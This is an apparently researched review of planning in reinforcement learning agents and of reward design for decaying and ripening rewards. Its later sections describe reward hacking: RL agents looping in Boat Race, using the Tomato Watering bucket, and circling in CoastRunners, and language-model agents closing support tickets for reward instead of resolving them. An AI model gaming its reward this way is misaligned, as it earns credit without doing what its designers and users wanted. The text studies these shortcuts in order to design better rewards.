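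Automatic curricula have trouble with the plant too. Many of them give the agent more practice on tasks where it has recently improved. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that this gives no guidance on tasks where the agent has made no progress yet. So before training, they ask a language model which tasks help with others, and which skills would suggest that the agent is ready for a task it hasn't solved. They tested this on 256 goals in Craftax. When they aimed the curriculum at a single goal, the agent made substantial progress on some goals where it made little or none with the usual method. Well-timed practice doesn't shorten the wait for the plant to ripen, though, so a designer may still need to make the first saplings ripen faster.

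### How agents came to eat the plant

More training alone did not solve the problem at first. After one billion steps in Craftax-Classic, a fast reimplementation of Crafter, PPO with memory reliably unlocked every achievement except collecting diamonds, which it did fairly often, and eating plants, which Matthews and colleagues report it did very rarely.

Park and colleagues have since trained an agent that usually succeeds. They also used PPO with memory in Craftax-Classic, but trained it for ten billion steps and subtracted 10 points whenever it died. The agent received a direct description of its surroundings instead of an image. Its Crafter score was 97.3. The score combines the success rates for all 22 achievements, and one near-zero rate lowers it a lot. An agent that unlocked everything else in every episode but never ate a plant would score only about 81. To reach 97.3, an agent has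 to eat one in at least about 55% of episodes.

The penalty for dying seems to have mattered a great deal. Without it, the agent's episodes ended early, once it had no more achievements within reach. Park and colleagues also trained networks to imitate recordings of different agents. The network that imitated an agent trained without the penalty scored 77.7, and its episodes averaged 324 steps, which leaves little time for a sapling to ripen. The network that imitated the agent trained with the penalty scored 97.8 and averaged about 7,200 steps per episode. Even when the original agent had trained with the penalty for only one billion steps, its imitator scored 92.9, which requires eating a plant in at least 19% of episodes.

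The amount of training still mattered. After an agent had trained with the penalty for 500 million steps, its imitator scored only 64.8, and most of the improvement came after that point. Agents in ForageWorld, another foraging environment, also changed their behaviour late in training.

Park and colleagues suggest that longer survival lets the agent wait for crops to ripen, but the agent may not have planted its saplings in order to eat them. With its discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away is weighted at about 5% of its value, while planting gives a reward of 1 immediately. The agent could plant for the immediate reward, stay alive because dying would greatly reduce its return, and eat any ripe plant it later found. Retraining it without the reward for planting would help to separate the two explanations, because an agent that planted only for that reward would then have no reason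 to plant.

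## Do trained agents plan, or only react?

An agent gets the same score for eating a ripe plant whether or not it planted it for that purpose. To tell the two cases apart, researchers change the task after training, read the agent's internal activity, or alter that activity and watch what the agent does.

### What would count as planning

Researchers don't agree on a definition of planning. Zalabak (2026), in a study of foraging, treats it as model-based reinforcement learning, in which the learner chooses actions by simulating their consequences in an internal model of its environment. An agent that only repeats actions that earned reward before doesn't plan under this definition, however good its choices are.

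Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, preferred to judge planning by behaviour. They gave the example of a network that has learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. Its moves would show the same foresight, even if it never explicitly simulated the future. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also consider how an agent chooses its actions. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. A model-free agent could qualify, because the definition doesn't restrict how it makes the predictions.

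A good visiting order is the most obvious evidence of planning but also the weakest, because an agent can learn one without planning. If an agent in the three-goal maze has learned the order B, A, R from separate value estimates for every step, it computes nothing about A while it walks to B. Thousands of earlier episodes have already shaped the estimates.

A harder test changes the decay rates after training, with learning switched off. Suppose A now loses 1 point per step and B loses 0.2, the reverse of before. The best order becomes A, B, R, which earns 24.8, while the old order earns 21.6. If an agent can see the new rates and switches immediately, it can't just be following a memorised route. It could still be following the simple rule of going first to the goal that is losing value fastest. When the arms are equally long, that rule gives the right order without any prediction of later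 visits, and an agent trained on many different rates could learn it. Even a greedy agent gets the order right in this example. An agent that fails the test may still be planning, but with outdated estimates of the rates.

Researchers can also look for internal states that predict later moves. They usually train a probe, a simple model that uses the network's activity to predict something such as where the agent will be in 50 steps. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about the future, but this can also be true of an agent with fixed habits. If an agent always visits A after B, a unit that only records that B is gone predicts the next visit perfectly. The activity that rose before agents left a patch in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* could likewise occur without planning.

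Altering an agent's internal state can show that the agent uses the information held there, but the change may only have forced the next move. The evidence for planning is stronger if researchers change what the network represents about a later step and the agent then makes a different choice at an earlier one.

### Blocking a later reward

That kind of dependence can also be tested from outside, without access to the network. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that some actions are worth taking only because of a later action they make possible. In their example, an agent in a maze goes slightly out of its way to fetch a key, which opens a door to a shortcut. If the door is blocked and the agent knows this in advance, it has no reason to fetch the key. They define the strategic link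 score as

π(set-up) − π(set-up when the pay-off is blocked)

where π is the probability that the agent takes the earlier, "set-up" decision. A score of 1 means that the agent always fetches the key when the door works and never does when it is blocked. A score of 0 means that the block makes no difference.

In the original three-goal maze, going to B first makes sense only because A will still be worth 8.8 at step 6. Suppose a gate closes A's arm permanently at step 5, and the agent can see from the start that this will happen. If it goes to B first, it can earn at most 16, from B at step 2 and a fully ripe R at step 10. The order A, B, R still earns 21.6. An agent that looks ahead should switch its first visit from B to A, which gives a link score of 1. With or without the gate, an agent with a fixed habit goes to B first and a greedy agent goes to A first, so both score 0.

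The test shows whether an agent looks ahead as it acts only if the agent's learning is switched off. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez's definition compares two policies, one computed for the normal environment and one for the blocked environment. If computing a policy means training an agent, then even an agent with a simple table of values will stop going to B after enough practice with the gate, and the score will describe what training produces. The agent must also have encountered gates during training, or it will have had no chance to learn what a closing gate means.

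### Revisiting food in ForageWorld

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) looked for planning in a setting where food runs out and returns. ForageWorld is a 96-by-96 gridworld adapted from Craftax, and the agent sees only the 9-by-11 block of cells around it. The agent eats cows, which appear at fixed patches and wander. Eating them depletes the patch, which refills slowly. Lakes never run dry. The agent also has to sleep, and predators chase it. Every episode has a new map.

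On each step the agent receives a reward of 0.5 if its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one below half. Eating is rewarded only through its effect on these levels, so a meal is worth more to a hungry agent than to a full one.

The agent was model-free, used PPO and a recurrent network of 512 units, and trained for 3 billion steps. In some experiments, the network was also trained to output the agent's current position relative to its starting point, using the true position as the target.

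Early in training, the agents stayed near the start for long periods. At about 20,000 of roughly 46,000 training iterations, they abruptly began to travel farther, balance food and water better, and make tools much more often. The cause isn't clear. Simmons-Edler and colleagues pruned most of the network's connections partway through training, and their baseline settings list the pruning step as 20,000. If that number counts iterations, the pruning coincided with the shift. Agents without pruning performed about as well in the end, so pruning isn't necessary for good foraging, but it could have affected when the shift happened.

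Trained agents began each episode by walking in loops out from their starting point, each loop covering new ground. Once they had seen much of the arena, they mostly walked directly between patches they had already found. Agents without the memory of a recurrent network often got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 7,978 revisiting decisions by five agents to find out how the agents chose between patches. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows. They also tended to avoid patches where they had met more predators or had eaten more often, but these effects were much smaller.

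The agents were evidently not wandering at random, but the model explains only a modest part of their choices (its pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit, is 0.12) and leaves out distance. Recently visited patches are usually also nearby, so the agents' preference for them may partly be a preference for short walks. They have also had less time to refill, and the model can't show whether the agents weighed that against the longer walk to other patches.

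### Reading future positions

The main evidence for planning in ForageWorld comes from linear probes, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained to predict the agent's past and future positions from its internal activity at a single moment. They fitted the probes to the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest. The probes predicted positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past and future more accurately than a baseline derived from the agent's average movement.

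When the team removed the position-prediction objective from training, decoding accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the objective improved the agent's performance and made its internal activity easier to interpret. But the result also weakens the case for planning, because the objective trains the network to represent the agent's current position. A probe can use that position to predict a good deal about where the agent will be later. An agent 45 cells east of the centre of a 96-cell arena has almost no room to go farther east, so a probe that predicts a move west will often be right. Momentum also helps over shorter distances, since an agent halfway along a straight path will probably keep going.

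Sleep may also help the probe. Trained agents slept on about 26% of steps, and a sleeping agent doesn't move. A probe with access to the current position and some sign of sleep could beat a baseline built on average movement by predicting that the agent will stay where it is. The agent doesn't need to have considered a route in any of these cases. A useful control would be to give a second probe only the agent's position, heading and energy level, and measure how much better the full internal activity predicts the future.

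Agents without the position objective also moved much like the others, although they did worse in large arenas. Much of the behaviour therefore doesn't seem to depend on the information that the probes decode. However, these agents may have stored the same information in a form that a linear probe can't read. Altering the decoded positions and checking whether the agent changes route would help show whether it uses them, but the study only analysed behaviour, decoded information and removed parts of the agent.

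The final version of the paper (NeurIPS 2025) still uses the cautious phrase "planning-like behavior" in its abstract. In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) more boldly call the decoding "a strong indicator of planning". They stress that nothing in the training objective required the agent to plan or to model its environment. They also concede that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent plans, since one walking towards food could be planning its route, deciding from moment to moment, or following a simple rule. They suggest that planning may not be a yes-or-no property.

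That may well be right, but the article doesn't discuss why the decoding disappears without the position objective. Even if planning comes in degrees, a probe's range may not measure the degree, because an agent that paced back and forth along a wall would be predictable hundreds of steps ahead even if it didn't plan.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies a stricter standard to language models. It counts something as planning only if the internal feature has a causal effect on the word that the model supposedly planned. In one experiment, models had to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. Probes could predict which animal a model would name from its activity at the end of the prompt, with moderate success for the best models (an F1 score near 0.6, where 1 is perfect). But the animal features seemed to fail the causal test, and the paper concludes that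 planning was unlikely. ForageWorld's decoded positions have yet to pass such a test. Because the language-model experiment involved a choice of word, it provides no evidence about how these models handle rewards that change over time.

### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

The best evidence that a model-free agent can plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so one wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The values don't change with time as they do in the three-goal maze, but the order of moves matters a great deal.

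Guez and colleagues proposed three behavioural signs of planning: coping with new situations, learning from relatively little data, and doing better with more time to think. They trained a model-free agent whose internal activity is laid out as a grid matching the board. Its network runs three times before every move. After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of test levels, compared with 96% for a large network without recurrence. The agent had trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

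In a test of the effect of thinking time, the trained agent had to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level. It then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. An agent that only looked up a move for each board would not benefit from extra steps on the same board, so the gain shows that the network keeps computing something useful during those steps. This is consistent with searching for a solution, but the network could also just need several steps to process a complicated board.

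*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) repeated the experiment with a similar agent. The benefit of thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It then grew for hard levels and shrank for medium ones, perhaps because the agent no longer needed extra time to solve them. The trained agent also often paused of its own accord before moving.

This test would need a change to work with decaying and ripening rewards. In the three-goal maze, R would ripen and A and B would decay during a few idle steps at the start, so the score would change even if the agent did no thinking. The designer would have to keep the reward values fixed during those steps.

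### Altering the agent's plan

Bush and colleagues tested a Sokoban agent of the same design against their own definition of planning. They first trained probes to predict, for every square on the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the network's 32 activity values for that square. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what the agent would do.

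The team drew the predictions as arrows, which joined into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. In some levels the network first formed an obvious route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. When the team held the agent still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate as the network kept running.

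Then they altered the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long route. In one set of levels the agent had to walk to another part of the board, and in the other it had to push a box to a target. They added the activity pattern that the probes associated with "never" to the squares of the short route. They added the pattern for moving in the direction of the long route to one square at its start, and left the rest of that route unchanged. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when the added patterns came from random probes instead.

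| Network layer altered | Agent's route | Random patterns | Box's route | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets. The evidence is therefore weakest for box routes in the first layer and strongest in the third. The researchers marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to find the rest itself. In the examples shown, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, which would be hard to explain if the marking had only forced a single move.

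The intervention shows that the agent uses these internal representations, but it can't show on its own that the agent compares routes. The team added the "never" pattern to the short route on every step, so the pattern may have acted like a wall that only the agent could see. A planner would go round such a wall, but so might a reactive agent that had seen many walls in training.

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies with more accurate decoded plans gained more from extra thinking time, which suggests that the agent uses the time to improve its plans. Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans consists mainly of examples in which it dropped a bad one. They also found signs of planning in an agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man game and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network, but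 they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how such a network forms its plans. The network has 96 channels, each with one activity value per square. The team identified 59 of them as "path channels", which store future moves. For example, high activity at a square in a "right" channel means the agent will later push a box right from that square.

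To check this, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute what it could from the current board. Erasing the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for the same number of randomly chosen path channels. The agent therefore relies on plans it carries over from one move to the next.

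The network extends its plans through small blocks of weights that connect neighbouring squares. If a box is going to move right from one square, these weights raise the activity of the "right" channel in the next square along. Other blocks extend plans backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few moves, which allows an alternative to form. When two routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

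The weights thus encode where a box ends up after each push, which is part of a model of the environment. The agent learned some ability to predict what happens next, although it is model-free and nobody designed it to do so. This makes the wall explanation less convincing, because the mechanism that lengthens, prunes and selects routes is visible in the weights. Taufeeque and colleagues also used this mechanism to predict how the agent could handle larger boards. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when they made the extension weights 1.4 times stronger. They studied one network in detail and found the same kinds of channels and weights in four others.

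Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery*, tested whether teams of language models could rediscover what Bush and colleagues found in Sokoban. They gave the teams a trained Sokoban agent, but no access to the web or the original results, and asked whether the agent formed plans. On average, the teams recovered 8.33 of the 11 findings. They were better at finding probes than at altering plans, and they missed that the agent searches in both directions. This is only a partial replication because Chung worked on both studies, the original paper supplied the scoring criteria, and the language models may have seen that paper in training. But recall is unlikely to explain the whole result, since other research systems built on the same kinds of models recovered at most 19% of the findings.

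Some path channels also record the order of pushes. When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the first box has passed. An agent that collects decaying and ripening rewards would need something similar, along with a prediction of what each goal will be worth on arrival. In the three-goal maze, a researcher could probe for A's predicted value at step 6 while the agent is still at the start, and then lower that prediction. An agent that plans should then go to A first.

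## How can the reward design pay for shortcuts?

An agent that looks ahead will plan for whatever earns reward, so it may take a shortcut, which is behaviour that earns reward without doing what the designer wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *Specification gaming* that a very good learning method may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. Shortcuts are therefore a particular problem for tests of planning, because the best planners are the most likely to find them. Researchers can detect shortcuts by using a performance measure that the agent never sees to score what the designer wanted.

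### Laps and loops in Boat Race

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces several small environments with hidden measures. In one, Boat Race, the agent steers a boat around a ring of eight cells with an arrow tile in the middle of each side. Entering an arrow tile clockwise adds 3 to the reward, and every step subtracts 1. A lap crosses four arrows in eight steps, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4. The boat can also step on and off the same arrow repeatedly, which earns 3 − 2 = 1 every two steps. Both strategies average 0.5 per step, or 50 over a 100-step episode. The hidden measure is clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement, so going back and forth scores about zero.

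Discounting can't break this tie. A boat that starts in a corner and sails laps receives 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on, and so does a boat that goes back and forth on the first arrow.

The agent faces the tie again at every arrow, where it can continue or return to the corner it came from. Either move reduces its reward by 1 and leaves it one step from an arrow. An agent with a fixed choice for each cell completes laps only if it continues at all four arrows, which is one of 16 equally rewarding combinations. In the other 15, it gets stuck at the first arrow where it turns back. Learning doesn't choose between tied moves with equal probability, but the count gives some idea of why a reward-maximising agent might rarely finish a lap.

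Leike and colleagues trained two model-free agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to earn a high reward by going back and forth. An extra reward of 1 per completed lap would have made laps the better choice at any discount factor, because the two strategies otherwise earn identical rewards. Adding four empty cells to the track would instead have favored going back and forth, which would still earn 0.5 per step, while a lap would earn nothing overall.

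Boat Race simplifies a problem that OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes in the video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish a boat race, but they score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race and used the game in an internal benchmark. The trained agent instead circled in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing each circuit to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

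The agent's timing was impressive. It collected regrowing rewards as soon as they returned, as a good scheduler should, and might have passed a test of scheduling. But it failed at racing, and the score alone didn't show this.

### A bucket in the tomato garden

Another environment by Leike and colleagues, Tomato Watering, has rewards that decay. The agent waters plants by walking onto their cells, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out on every step. Its reward on each step depends on how many plants look watered. A watered plant has about an even chance of drying out within 23 steps, so the agent has to keep going round the garden.

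The garden also contains a bucket. When the agent enters the bucket's cell, it sees every plant as watered, although the plants don't change. The reward depends on what the agent sees, while the hidden measure counts the plants that are really watered.

Here the shortcut earns more reward than the intended behaviour. If the agent waters each plant once every 20 steps, about 76% of the plants are watered on average. From inside the bucket, all of them look watered, and the agent doesn't need to walk anywhere. Once the agent has made up for the reward it missed on the way there, no watering route can earn more. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to use the bucket.

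Leike and colleagues consider the objection that such tasks are unfair because the agent has no way to tell the bucket from an ingenious solution, like a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. They reply that designers will often specify rewards badly in practice, and that an agent should follow the spirit of its objective. They add that an agent has a reason to overcome an obstacle that lowers its reward, but no reason to correct a fault in the reward itself.

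That reply justifies studying these tasks, but it doesn't make the results evidence of poor planning, because an agent that walks straight to the bucket and stays there may have planned perfectly for the reward it received.

### Language models on the same boards

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted these environments to text and tested four language models. Each model received the board as a grid of characters, along with its last four moves and the available actions. The prompt mentioned neither the goal nor the reward. Episodes lasted 50 steps, so in Boat Race perfect laps and a perfect loop would both earn a reward of about 25, but the laps would score about 50 on the hidden measure.

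| Model | Boat Race reward | Boat Race hidden score | Tomato reward | Tomato hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed nearly perfect laps. In the episode that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate, GPT-5-mini got stuck moving between two cells after step 36. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been oscillating, but it carried on.

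Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit, but GPT-5-mini earned less than half the reward of a perfect loop, and less than the model that sailed laps. It also never saw the reward, so it couldn't have been pursuing it. A simpler explanation is that it didn't work out what the game was about.

The tomato results are closer to the problem that Leike and colleagues had in mind. Three of the models earned far more reward than their hidden scores justified, which suggests that they spent time in the bucket. The reward was again hidden from them, but in the bucket their observations showed all the plants as watered. A model that had correctly inferred the goal might have taken this as success. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's reward matched its hidden score, so it apparently never used the bucket, and it kept the most plants watered.

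To test whether missing instructions explained the failures, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its objective in Boat Race was to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, well below the 48.4 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without that instruction. They conclude that missing instructions are not the main cause. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, and the rest may reflect a difference in ability. The test also used a model that wasn't exploiting anything, since its reward had been negative. Giving GPT-5-mini the same instruction would have been more informative.

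### Training on the reward

The objection about the missing reward is weaker once training begins, because the reward then shapes the model's behaviour even if the prompt doesn't mention it. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Their method runs several episodes from the same start and makes the actions in the higher-scoring episodes more likely.

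All four models learned the back-and-forth loop in Boat Race. The two largest, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, reached a reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Before training, the 7-billion model had a reward of −24 and a hidden score of −23. Training improved both numbers, but the model learned to collect arrows without making progress around the course. Training of the 14-billion model stopped before it had fully settled, for lack of computing budget.

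Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to poor exploration, because the models never tried a full lap. Better exploration could help a model find laps, but a lap earns no more than the loop, so the model would have no reason to prefer laps unless the reward changed. They also added a standard bonus for varied outputs, but the models still learned the loop at a low setting, and their outputs became incoherent at a high one.

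In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and told them the reward rules. The prompt asked them to maximise reward over 20 steps of Boat Race, without mentioning laps. Both sailed perfect laps, earning a reward of 10 and a hidden score of 20. The loop would also have earned 10, so the models chose the intended behaviour when the shortcut offered no extra reward.

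Gallego then had the models review their own episodes and rewrite their strategies to improve their reward. Claude's typical reward fell from 10 to −5, and its hidden score fell to −10. This is better described as a mistake than as reward hacking, Gallego's term for it, because the new strategy did worse on both measures.

In a second task by Gallego, the shortcut earned more reward than doing the work properly. The model handles ten support tickets. Resolving a ticket adds 1 to both the reward and a hidden score, while simply closing it adds 3 to the reward but subtracts 1 from the hidden score. By default, both models closed all ten, for a reward of 30 and a hidden score of −10. When Gallego added an unexplained warning after each harmful action, both models learned to resolve every ticket. Together, the two tasks suggest that whether a shortcut increases the reward matters more than whether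 it exists, although each result comes from only three repetitions. Stronger models have since appeared and may behave differently.

### When dying early pays

If an agent can end the episode by dying, a penalty per step may encourage it to die.

Çağatan and Zhao saw this in Island Navigation, another of the gridworlds by Leike and colleagues. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, and entering the water ends the episode. The models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. The model with 14 billion parameters learned to reach the goal reliably in only one training run.

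Reaching the goal takes about four steps and earns 46, so dying is far from the best policy. It only has to beat what an unskilled agent would otherwise get. Suppose the agent can enter the water on its second step, for a total of −2. If it heads for the goal instead, it succeeds with probability p and otherwise wanders until step 50. Heading for the goal is better when

46p − 50(1 − p) > −2

which requires p to be above one half. Until the agent succeeds in more than half of its attempts, training can favour the water. With the original limit of 100 steps, it would need to succeed about two thirds of the time, because failed attempts cost more.

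Çağatan and Zhao found that the models mistook water for the goal, probably because both end the episode, so the models may not have been choosing death itself. The step penalties rewarded this mistake, because ending the episode sooner meant fewer penalties.

An agent does better by dying than by waiting for the time limit when the death penalty is smaller than the remaining step penalties. Animal-AI prevents this, because an agent that touches a death zone loses 1 plus the penalties for the steps already taken, while one that waits for the time limit loses only 1 in total. With the same death penalty but a fixed step penalty of 0.01 and a limit of 500 steps, an agent would lose 5 by waiting and only 1.1 by dying on step 10.

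This loophole is especially harmful when rewards ripen, because the agent receives only penalties while it waits for a goal to gain value. If the penalty for dying is small, the agent may learn to die before it has ever seen a ripe goal. A positive reward for each step in good health, like the one in ForageWorld, avoids this because an agent that dies loses all its later rewards.

### When a reward refreshes too easily

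Rewards that refill can create a different loophole. In the earlier example of a patch that starts at 10 and loses 20% per step, an agent that travels between patches averages at most 4.22 per step. If the patch refills whenever the agent leaves it, the agent can stay for three steps, collect 24.4, leave for one step and return. By repeating this, it averages 6.1 per step without visiting another patch.

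This agent would also pass a check against the marginal value theorem. A fourth step in the patch would bring 5.12, less than its average of 6.1, so it leaves at the optimal time under the theorem. Its shortcut is to reduce the travel time to one step, and an observer would have to look at where the agent goes to detect this.

*Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* prevents agents from refilling a patch by stepping out and straight back in, because a patch refills only when the agent enters the other one. With a 58-step walk between patches, the best average reward is only about 40% of the starting rate. If leaving had refilled the patch and the trip out and back had taken one step, an agent could have averaged about 87% by leaving briefly every 14 steps or so, and the study would have measured how well agents step back and forth across a boundary.

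A similar rule would fix Boat Race. If an arrow gave its reward again only after the boat had crossed the next arrow, going back and forth would earn 3 once and then lose 1 per step.

Refilling on a timer is less reliable. The targets in CoastRunners came back after a delay regardless of where the boat was, so the agent could circle nearby until they returned. A designer who uses a timer has to make it slow enough that waiting near the targets yields less reward than continuing along the course.

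### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

Some shortcuts come from attempts to help the agent learn. Reward shaping gives the agent extra rewards on the way to a goal, so it doesn't have to find the goal by chance. Designers may be tempted to use shaping to teach agents to wait for ripening rewards.

A poorly chosen bonus can make things worse by rewarding delay. Suppose a goal ripens from 0 to 10 in ten steps, and the designer adds 0.5 for every step the agent spends beside it. In an episode of 100 steps, an agent that collects the goal as soon as it is ripe gets about 15. An agent that stays beside it gets about 50 in bonuses, so the best plan is to put off collecting until the end of the episode. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example, in which a robot footballer receives a bonus for getting the ball and the bonuses outweigh the reward for scoring.

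Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add bonuses without changing the best policy. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher closer to a goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Without discounting, moving from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 5 earns 3, and moving back loses 3. However long the route, the bonuses add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the agent returns to where it started, they add up to zero, so it can't profit by going in circles.

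With discounting, the bonuses over n steps add up to γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start). In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows if the potentials are bounded. The bonuses therefore change the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(start), so they don't affect which policy is best.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves the converse, that any bonus without this form can make a worse policy look best in some environments. A designer therefore needs to know more about the environment to be sure that such a bonus is safe.

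Potential-based shaping doesn't necessarily make learning much faster. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, found that it sped up learning only marginally for a humanoid robot, but the bonuses were easier to tune than ordinary ones because their exact size mattered less.

### Potentials that change with time

For decaying and ripening rewards, a natural potential is the goal's current value, which changes even when the agent stands still. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee still holds if the bonus uses each potential at the time the agent reached that state:

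F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is when the agent arrived in s, and t′ is when it arrived in s′.

Suppose an agent is beside a goal that starts at 0 and gains 1 per step up to 10. The potential is the goal's current value until the agent collects it, and 0 afterwards. Without discounting, each step of waiting earns a shaping bonus of 1. If the agent collects the goal at step 5, it has already received 4 in bonuses. It then gets 5 for the goal and loses 4 because the potential drops to 0, for a total of 5. If it waits until step 10, its total is 10. Both totals are the same as without shaping, but the agent is rewarded at each step of waiting, so it doesn't have to reach step 10 by luck to learn that waiting is worthwhile.

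The formula has to use each state's potential at the time the agent was in that state. Suppose a goal loses 1 per step, and the potential is the goal's current value when the agent is beside it and 0 elsewhere. An agent that reaches the goal when it is worth 8 gains 8, then loses the same 8 if it moves away on the next step. If the program instead looked up both potentials at the current time, the agent would lose only 7, because the goal would have decayed in the meantime. The agent could then gain 1 from every trip towards the goal and back.

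Devlin and Kudenko's proof sums an endless sequence of rewards, but an episode that ends after T steps leaves the term γᵀΦ(end). In the ripening example, an agent that never collects the goal would therefore keep 10 points of bonuses for watching it ripen. The designer can prevent this by setting the potential to 0 when the episode ends, so that the last step subtracts the 10 points.

Devlin and Kudenko also explain that shaping bonuses from a fixed potential have the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at the potentials, so they amount to a first guess about which states are good. If the potential changes, no set of starting estimates can have the same effect, because the designer keeps revising the guess while the agent learns.

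### What shaping cannot fix

Potential-based shaping keeps the best policy the same, so it preserves any shortcut that the main reward already favours. In Tomato Watering, the bucket would remain the best choice under any potential. The designer has to change the main reward, for example by basing it on the plants themselves instead of the agent's view of them. That is easy in a simulation but may be impossible for a robot whose only information comes from its own sensors. Island Navigation is a better candidate for shaping, because reaching the goal already earns the most reward and a potential that rises towards the goal could help the agent get there.

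Leike and colleagues say that one way to understand the fault in Boat Race is that its reward is not potential-based. But replacing the arrow rewards with bonuses based on a potential that depends only on the boat's position would not lead the boat to complete laps. A lap ends where it began, so its bonuses would cancel too, leaving only the step penalties.

The main reward has to be for completing laps, and shaping can then spread that reward along the track. Suppose a completed lap earns 12, and the potential is 3 times the number of arrows the boat has crossed in order since its last lap. Without discounting, each of the first three arrows earns 3. The fourth earns 12 for the lap but loses 9 as the count returns to zero, for a net 3. A boat that sails laps receives exactly the original rewards, but one that goes back and forth earns nothing for crossing the same arrow again. The agent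 needs to see the count because the same cell can now lead to different rewards.

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) generate such devices automatically in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*. A designer describes the task in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "reach a and later b", and a program turns the description into a monitor that tracks progress and gives rewards. They compared their monitors with hand-written rewards in three of the safety gridworlds, using a hidden measure of task completion averaged over training. The monitors did slightly better in Sokoban (53% against 50%) but worse in Island Navigation (77% against 97%) and Conveyor Belt (29% against 61%), so a precise description of the task can still be a poor reward for learning it.

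There is also a general limit on how safe a substitute reward can be. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* calls two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the return on one and lowers it on the other. When all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives the agent nothing to learn from.

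The result is less discouraging for a small, finite set of policies, where useful unhackable pairs always exist. It also covers every change of policy, but a designer may care mainly about the policies that earn the most reward. On a small board, a computer can find those before training starts. The designer should look at all of them, because in Boat Race a program that printed only one might print the intended laps, and the designer would miss the shortcut.

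## How can a test be built so that its score reflects planning?

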